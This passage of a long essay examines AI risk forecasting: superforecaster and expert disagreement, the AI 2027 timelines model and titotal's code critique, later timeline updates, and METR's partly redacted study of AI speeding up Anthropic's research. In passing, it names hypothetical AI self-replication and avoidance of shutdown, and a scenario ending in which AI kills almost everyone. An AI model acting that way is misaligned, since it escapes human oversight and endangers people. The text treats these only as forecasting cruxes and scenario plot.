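Carlsmith's reaction to the superforecasters is a small test of whether numbers bring people together. They were more worried than he was about the first half of the argument, giving higher probabilities to timing (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment difficulty (58%). They disagreed with him about what happens next, giving 25% to serious failures, 5% to disempowerment and 40% to catastrophe. These separate estimates were far more informative than their overall estimate of 1%.

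Even so, Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The forecasters' written arguments had mostly not persuaded him, and he wasn't sure that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to questions about 2070. He also saw less reason to defer to them on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which he considered largely an ethical question. He suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to argue about.

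The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others forecast better. Neither group persuaded the other much. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to figures from *The Economist* in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

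Perhaps the participants hadn't debated the question enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them were new to arguments about AI extinction and had about a dozen other questions to discuss. One participant commented on Carlsmith's post that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's second study, which ran in April and May 2023. The study dealt only with AI and looked for the causes of the disagreement. The researchers recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The worried group were experts whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism had recommended, and the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.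 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change was partly due to news events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

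Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would do most to change their estimates. As an example of a fairly informative one, imagine a worried person who puts the risk at 25%. They think some event has a 20% chance of happening, and they would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

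A worried person's present estimate of the risk has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they expected the evidence to reassure them on balance, they should already be less worried. The same is true of the sceptic. Evidence can bring the two closer, but only to the extent that they expect different evidence or would react to it differently.

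The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Better questions may exist, but the institute points out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

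The groups mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

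These dates reflected different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group stressed that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, whatever the steps were. This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's method, because someone with that view has no particular premise whose probability they would lower. Carlsmith had a milder version of the same doubt. He felt that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he tried to allow for this in his probabilities, but admitted that he did so only hazily. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether he had lowered a number for this reason or because of evidence about AI.

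The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. A commenter noticed one exception in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The worried group began its own case by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, but the sceptics left this out when they summarised that case. Each side apparently thought the outcome it doubted was the one that needed a long chain of events, and Soares and Carlsmith were divided over the same point.

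The study can't show whether the numbers helped, because it had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without them. It was also small, and the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly. Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had worked on joint projects with their intellectual rivals. About 34% of respondents said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought they now understood better when each side's theory holds.

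### How the forecasts have turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, which could in principle show whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%.

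This counts somewhat against the sceptics' belief in slow change. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were about existential risk. The questions are a weak test of judgment about AI because they also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Simple rules that assumed no change, or a continuing trend, were more accurate than the individual forecasters. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

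Even perfect scores on such questions would be relevant mainly to Carlsmith's timing premise. The superforecasters who reviewed his report already gave that premise an 80% probability, and their doubts about disempowerment are much harder to check in advance.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these estimates at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting how many of thousands of similar houses have burned down. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that human extinction caused by AI has no comparable group of events. People have proposed comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether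 anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things we need to know.

Their objection applies to low estimates as much as high ones. Thorstad's 0.00002% has no better statistical basis than Kokotajlo's 65%, and a government that ignored both would not have shown that the risk is small. The objection also fits the evidence from the two studies, in which informed people who worked on the question for weeks ended up with estimates more than a hundredfold apart.

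In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, defends publishing the estimates. He says decision-makers already rely on forecasts, even if they never state them. For example, a politician who holds a hearing on extinction from AI must think the risk is big enough to matter. If experts and forecasters publish their numbers, others can at least say whether they are more or less worried, and why. Karger accepts that both groups may be wrong.

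This is a good argument for stating estimates openly, but it doesn't make any of them reliable enough to decide how strict a law should be. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes also reporting what we don't know. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. The paper calls the lower figure "belief" and the higher one "plausibility". It recommends such measures for AI because most of our uncertainty about the risk comes from ignorance rather than chance.

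Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number, but it may not settle what to do. Suppose officials take the two groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, as the ends of the range. If a safety rule is worth adopting once the risk reaches 0.1%, it is justified at both ends, and nobody needs to agree on the probability. If the rule is worth adopting only when the risk is above 1%, the range doesn't settle whether to adopt it. Some of the sceptics in the institute's study seem to have thought that many precautions are easily justified. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are "too damn high".

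## Can outsiders find the errors in a published forecasting model?

Anyone with a calculator can check Carlsmith's multiplication. Simulations are harder to check because their conclusions depend on code that most readers never open. A famous simulation accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, an American company automates its programming in early 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and gets its AI to share human goals, and people survive.

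Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and a video about the scenario later got millions of views. The timelines forecast, one of five research supplements to the scenario, used a simulation to estimate when AI would take over programming at a leading AI company. Its main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic.

The title *AI 2027* suggested more confidence than the team had. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in April 2025, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2031 for Lifland. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the story's dates had matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years. The most likely year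 can come well before the median if the forecast gives a large chance to much later dates. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the forecast's shift to later dates look larger than it was.

### How the model reached its dates

The timelines forecast predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder". Such an AI could do as much as an AI company's whole programming staff would if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The model came in two versions, whose medians were 2027 and 2028. The simpler one worked like this:

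1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, with the next doubling taking 4.5 months.
2. Pick a curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling takes equally long, a 45% chance that each takes 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that doublings get slower.
3. Follow the curve until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic put this at a month and a half of human work, and Lifland put it at ten years.
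4. Add a few months for such an AI to become cheap, then shorten the whole period to allow for AI speeding up AI research.
5. Repeat the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges that the forecasters chose.

The curve with ever-shorter doublings caused most of the argument. Write T0 for the length of the first doubling, and a for the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T0, T0(1 − a), T0(1 − a)² and so on, so the first n of them take:

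t = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

Solving this for n, and then doubling the starting horizon H0 n times, gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − at/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

If a is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, which is negative, so H grows without limit as the bracket shrinks towards zero. The bracket reaches zero at t = T0/a, which with the model's values is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, or around the start of 2029. Beyond that point the formula gives nonsense. When the blogger titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

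The curve becomes infinite at time T0/a, which doesn't include H0, so the date is the same whatever AI can do at the start. The table shows how many months each curve takes to reach the two forecasters' thresholds. The calculations use a 2,000-hour work year and leave out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
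| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 44.6 months | 206 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 44.8 months | 234 months |

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Runs in which every doubling took the same amount of time now lasted many years, while runs in which each doubling was faster than the last still finished quickly.

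Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, discussed this test in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He agreed that it had exposed a fault but thought the fault could be fixed. The forecasters had built the model to forecast from 2025 onward, when AI could already do tasks lasting several minutes, and they could keep the doubling time constant until the horizon reached that length. He also thought that nonsensical output was acceptable for dates after AI had become superintelligent.

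Even with the repair, the result would depend heavily on the value of a, which is a more serious problem. With Lifland's ten-year threshold and constant T0, a superhuman coder arrives after 51 months if a is 5%, 37 months if it is 10%, and 28 months if it is 15%. The April model used 10% in every run with shrinking doublings, so the published spread of dates did not include uncertainty about a. Lifland told AXRP that he chose 10% because it "seems roughly reasonable".

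### What titotal found

Titotal is a computational physicist with no special expertise in AI. Titotal at first planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to look at the code because the audience kept growing. The code was short, at around 300 lines. The critique, written in titotal's spare time and published in June 2025, covers one of the five supplements and is almost as long as the supplement itself.

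One discovery was that the code for the model's second version, which the forecasters preferred, did not use the curve shown in the supplement. This version was supposed to start from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR compares AI with human experts. The curve was fitted to past scores and gave an 80% chance that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. The code instead used ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic had each entered by hand. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the curve had "informed" these estimates.

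Titotal also found that the model had not produced the graph the team used to publicise it. The team had drawn a separate curve on which each doubling was 15% easier, and had chosen 15% so that the superhuman coder would arrive at roughly the right point in the story. The graph showed one AI system with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest systems, which fitted the curve badly. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario's prose, later added new results to versions of this graph and presented them as weak evidence for the forecast.

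Another error was in the argument that each doubling takes less time than the last. The supplement argued that progress must be speeding up more than release dates suggest, because AI companies now release systems sooner after training them, but shorter delays make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company finished one system in January 2023 and released it seven months later, then finished another in January 2025 and released it after one month. The releases are 18 months apart, but the systems were finished 24 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates imply.

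Titotal then applied the forecasters' formula for AI-assisted research to past years. The forecasters had set the present speed of research at 1.1, representing a 10% boost from AI. But the formula put the speed in earlier years below 1, which implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the boost was between 3% and 30%.

titotal fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points. On the first, each doubling of the time horizon took 8.4% less time than the one before. The second, which titotal invented for the purpose, had growth that sped up gently. Both curves had three adjustable parameters and fitted the past about equally well, but by 2030 the time horizon was infinite on the first and a few months on the second. The data could not show which was right, so the forecasters had to choose on other grounds.

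Some objections were unsound. Titotal first called the hand-entered RE-Bench dates a "clear-cut falsehood" because the supplement didn't mention them, then found them in one of its tables and apologised. Titotal also complained that the forecasters had guessed the highest score AI could reach on RE-Bench, since a curve fitted without that guess would level off near the current score. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that such a curve would level off at 0.5, which made no sense because the tasks' reference solutions already scored 1.0. Mowshowitz considered this a nitpick, because any ceiling comfortably above human level gave about the same date.

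### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty for the errors. They accepted that the graph didn't represent the model, withdrew the argument about release dates, and said they might be better off without RE-Bench. They also promised to explain that even the runs they had called "exponential" sped up once AI helped with research, and that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment.

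They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. According to their reply, someone who was certain that doublings don't shrink by themselves, but accepted the rest of the model, would still get an over 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. If so, 2027 was worth taking seriously even without the disputed curve, although the median date depended on it. They first said that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but Lifland later added that it might.

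They also defended using judgment as an input. They said they couldn't yet test every part of the model against data without leaving out factors that matter, and Lifland strongly favoured letting forecasters adjust a number when they know something the data don't show. They said the forecast was "unfortunately" the best in the world and challenged others to do better, which comes close to the rule that it takes a model to beat a model. Titotal had already declined to offer a rival forecast because it would probably be just as shaky. Thomas Kwa in effect took up the challenge in February 2026 with the eight-parameter model for METR. In most of its simulations, AI research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

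One commenter suspected that the forecasters had tuned the technical details to match their intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to do this but probably did to some extent, and pointed out that building the model had changed his and Kokotajlo's minds. He admitted that the supplement didn't say prominently how much depended on guesses. But he was reluctant to add a warning, partly because he thought readers outside his community might dismiss the forecast as useless. He conceded that this reason may be a rationalisation.

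This is unusually direct evidence for Pfleiderer's and Romer's side. A modeller knew that labelling the guesses plainly would make some readers trust the forecast less, and he hesitated to do it. Lifland also recalled that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously. Still, the supplement showed three forecasts by different people side by side, one with a median of 2032, so an attentive reader could infer that judgment mattered a great deal.

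The timelines model also had less influence on the story than its place on the website suggested. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished this forecast late, when moving the story's events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team mostly used it to explain reasoning they already had. Another commenter recommended reading it as a check that the scenario didn't contradict sensible assumptions. That is a reasonable use, but many other scenarios would pass the same check. Titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, and on these the superhuman coder arrived anywhere from within a year to ten years out, or never.

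### Whether a flawed forecast is better than none

Titotal worried most that people were basing major life decisions on a "shoddy" model. Mowshowitz answered that people have to decide anyway, and that the usual alternative to a rough forecast is a made-up number or none. He thought titotal was holding a forecast about human affairs to the standards of physics. Another admirer of the critique argued that someone who stays in an ordinary career is also betting on a view of the future, and that far more people were doing too little about AI than too much.

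These are good reasons to publish a rough forecast, but they don't show how far readers should rely on it. A student considering leaving university to work on AI safety may decide differently if the date is 2035 instead of 2027. Mowshowitz concluded that the criticisms didn't overturn the basic picture and affected only "the price", by which he meant the dates. That is probably right about the scenario as a whole, but the timelines model was built to estimate a date, so an error in the date is serious for that model.

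He agreed with titotal that the model should have included more uncertainty. One of his readers pointed out that this uncertainty could not be symmetrical. A forecast made in 2025 for early 2027 can be at most about two years too late, but it can be decades too early. Adding uncertainty will therefore tend to move the forecast's median later.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who had long argued that warnings about AI need formal models and traditional peer review, thought the episode proved him right. Mowshowitz replied that the episode was itself peer review, because a qualified stranger had checked the work in public, the authors had corrected it, and anyone could read the exchange. Another reader objected that journals review papers before publishing them, and that most people who would ever read *AI 2027* had already read the uncorrected version.

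Both of them have a point. The public check was quick and thorough and cost the AI Futures Project $500, whereas Bill Keepin had needed about two years and a post at the institute whose energy model he was criticising. But titotal looked at the code only because millions of people had heard of the scenario, and a forecast that persuades only a few hundred officials might never attract such a critic.

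### What the modellers found themselves

Lifland's revised version appeared on the website in June 2025, shortly before the critique. It gave a range for *a* and moved the two medians to 2029 and 2030. It is unclear how much titotal influenced these changes. Mowshowitz describes the revision as a response to a draft of the critique, but Lifland had dated it to early May.

The larger change came in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. With every input at its middle value and shrinking doublings, the old model's superhuman coder arrived in January 2027. In the new one it arrived in December 2031. The project broke down the five-year difference:

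| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the programming | about 2 years |
| New parameter values, mainly for the growth of the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Progress also depends on computing power for experiments | about 1 year |

The two-year item came partly from a conceptual mistake. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Lifland told AXRP that even an AI that could speed up today's research a million times would achieve very little if software were already almost as efficient as it could ever be. The rest came from a bug in how the code estimated how much AI would help between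 2025 and full automation, and from a decision to use less optimistic estimates for that period.

Titotal had criticised this part of the model. The backwards run showed that something was wrong with the allowance for AI-assisted research, though the critique didn't identify diminishing returns as the reason. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they hadn't had time to look into that section closely, and Mowshowitz told them it was probably the top priority. The AI Futures Project says it hadn't realised it was making the assumption. The people who knew the model best found the mistake when they rebuilt it, in the section outsiders had already singled out.

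Lifland had allowed for such errors. He put his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, although his model's output was December 2028, largely because he expected the model to contain mistakes he didn't know about. Readers could see both figures, but the supplement gave no calculation for the adjustment, so critics couldn't check it.

The new model keeps the premise that titotal attacked hardest, that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. Lifland raised the chance of this from 45% to about 90%, though he now used a wide range of values for the parameter a. He argues that AI should eventually beat humans at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and a curve with constant doubling times never gets there. He also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, while going from a hundred-year project to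 a five-hundred-year one requires few. To choose a, he wrote down how hard each such jump seemed to him before he looked at what date this would imply, and then gave some weight to the past data.

That procedure protects against choosing a value to get a preferred date, but the value still depends on one person's sense of difficulty. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could legitimately get 2045, Lifland agreed. He called this unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extend and what level on that trend would count as full automation. The new website at least lets readers switch to constant doublings. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, that delays the forecast automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

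### Whether the forecast was close

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened. In February 2026 they estimated that, overall, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025, such as unreliable personal assistants and increasingly useful coding agents, also seemed right to them.

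The average combines very different results. In the scenario, AI systems improved from 72% to 85% on a test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Grouping the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the grouped method, which gave lower figures, for their headline number.

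The publicised graph was mistaken, and anyone who used it to judge the model would have wrongly concluded that the model's time horizon forecast was far too fast. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the graph.

Progress then sped up, and the team moved its dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited new METR results and the rapid spread of coding agents. Its new milestone was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than the "superhuman coder" used in the 2025 forecast.

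| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Part of the April shift came from Kokotajlo's new judgment of how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. He cut it from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he now estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

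By August the team estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for superhuman AI researchers to 2027. Nobody can judge the scenario's central prediction until that year is over. So far, though, it has been much closer to correct than a reader of titotal's critique might have expected, and closer than the corrected model of December 2025 suggested.

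### Whether the model justified it

A forecast of an early date can turn out right even if the calculation behind it was wrong. A model that wrongly assumes research has no diminishing returns could still correctly predict that AI will take over programming in 2027, if another part of the model assumes progress that is too slow or the errors happen to cancel out.

Nor could the good match with METR's results in 2025 show that doublings were shrinking. Starting from the model's own values in April 2025, and again leaving out any speed-up from AI research, the two main curves give these horizons:

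| Months later | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 40 | about 120 hours | about 240 years of work |

After nine months the curves differ by five minutes, far less than the measurement uncertainty. By the time they separate clearly, METR was struggling to measure such long tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at a 50% success rate would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, wide enough to include both entries in the table's middle row. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the earlier forecast much too conservative, but also warned that METR's tests were nearly too easy for the newest systems.

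In August 2026 the modellers themselves conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses": nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how fast the doubling times shrink. Titotal had raised the problem with doubling times fourteen months earlier, and the gap between Jurkovic's estimate of six weeks and Lifland's of ten years had shown from the start how uncertain the required horizon was.

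The team kept time horizons as one of three methods and added two others, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The simple form of the preferred method has three inputs. Kokotajlo chose a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 for full automation, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus 1. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for full automation.

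A critic can test this forecast in a minute by changing the starting speed-up. The lowest figure in a METR experiment was 1.04. With that value, the speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings and delays the forecast date to spring 2030. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which brings the date forward to autumn 2027. No value of any input makes the curve infinite on a fixed date, so readers can see much more easily what they would have to dispute.

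All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues considered mildly encouraging. But the agreement means less than it would if the methods were independent, because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three. According to a footnote, they may have leaned unconsciously towards dates they already believed, and Lifland had looked at the simple method's results before choosing his own inputs for it.

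The new method also depends on the speed-up from AI, which outsiders can't easily measure. METR thought its own experiment understated the speed-up, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Kokotajlo thought the Anthropic employees who were surveyed probably overstated it. His figure of 2 reflects his judgment of how far to trust each source, and only Anthropic can repeat its survey.

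## Can outsiders check a model built on company data?

Titotal was able to critique the *AI 2027* forecast in detail because the code and the forecasters' guesses were public. In November 2026 the same forecasters moved their date for superhuman AI researchers to 2027. Although anyone can still run their model, the evidence that most changed their minds came from inside one company, and very few people can see it.

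Their source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. Anthropic had let METR study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's team spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

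The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models.

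METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

### From two numbers to a forecast

Lifland and colleagues turned these two figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If AI and other causes multiply together to double the pace, and AI supplies 80% of the doubling, its share is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The other causes supply 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. The same sum with other inputs gives:

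| Anthropic's pace compared with before | Speed-up from AI if it caused 50% | If it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 times | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 |

These differences affect whether the speed-up is surprising. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that year. METR's low figure of 1.3, with 80% due to AI, would fit that expectation. A speed-up of 1.7 shocked even the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive one, had implied a chance of under 4% that a speed-up that large would occur by November.

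The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which research to pursue, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
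| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

In the last method, the forecasters keep only the simulated futures in which AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, and look at what happens in those. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast date moved later, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is more gradual than in most simulated futures that reach 1.7.

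This is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence, but it treats METR's estimate as correct. Suppose someone trusted the old model and gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more. Suppose also that METR would publish such an estimate 60% of the time if the speed-up was real, and 5% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that it is real is then:

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 1/3

If METR would make that mistake only 1% of the time, the answer is 71%. Lifland and colleagues had good reasons to doubt their old model and looked for what had gone wrong. But readers would need to see what METR saw to judge whether 5% or 1% is closer to the truth.

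The method that uses workers' reports has a different weakness, because its results depend on the survey question. METR (2026) surveyed people in the spring about how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers about the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A forecaster has to decide whether speed or value is closer to research progress, and METR gave tentative reasons to think even the lower answers were too high.

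Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version, drew a further conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work about tenfold:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power grows no faster than before, then methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.
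2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace varies with the square root of labour, so a pace 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported a figure of about 12, which Cotra found surprisingly close. The second step depends heavily on how much weight labour gets relative to experiments. For a pace 2.5 times as fast, Cotra's assumption gives 2.5², or about 6 times the labour. If labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, the answer would be 2.5^(1/0.7), or about 4. With those weights reversed, it would be about 21. Anyone can do these sums, but the best evidence about the weights is inside AI companies.

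### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose any removals, and wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence for the 2 in the calculation 2^0.8, but almost none for the 0.8.

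Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. It also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for allowing the study, wished it had redacted less, and urged the US Congress to obtain the full report. A British parliamentary committee asked for it, but Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December. White (2026) said the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that he understood the case against publication, but that it didn't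 rule out giving the committee a confidential copy. He asked for one by 11 December.

The reason for the redactions is serious. If the report explains how Anthropic speeds up its research, publishing that explanation could accelerate the race that worries the report's readers. Byrne's answer is also strong, because a confidential copy would carry much less of that risk.

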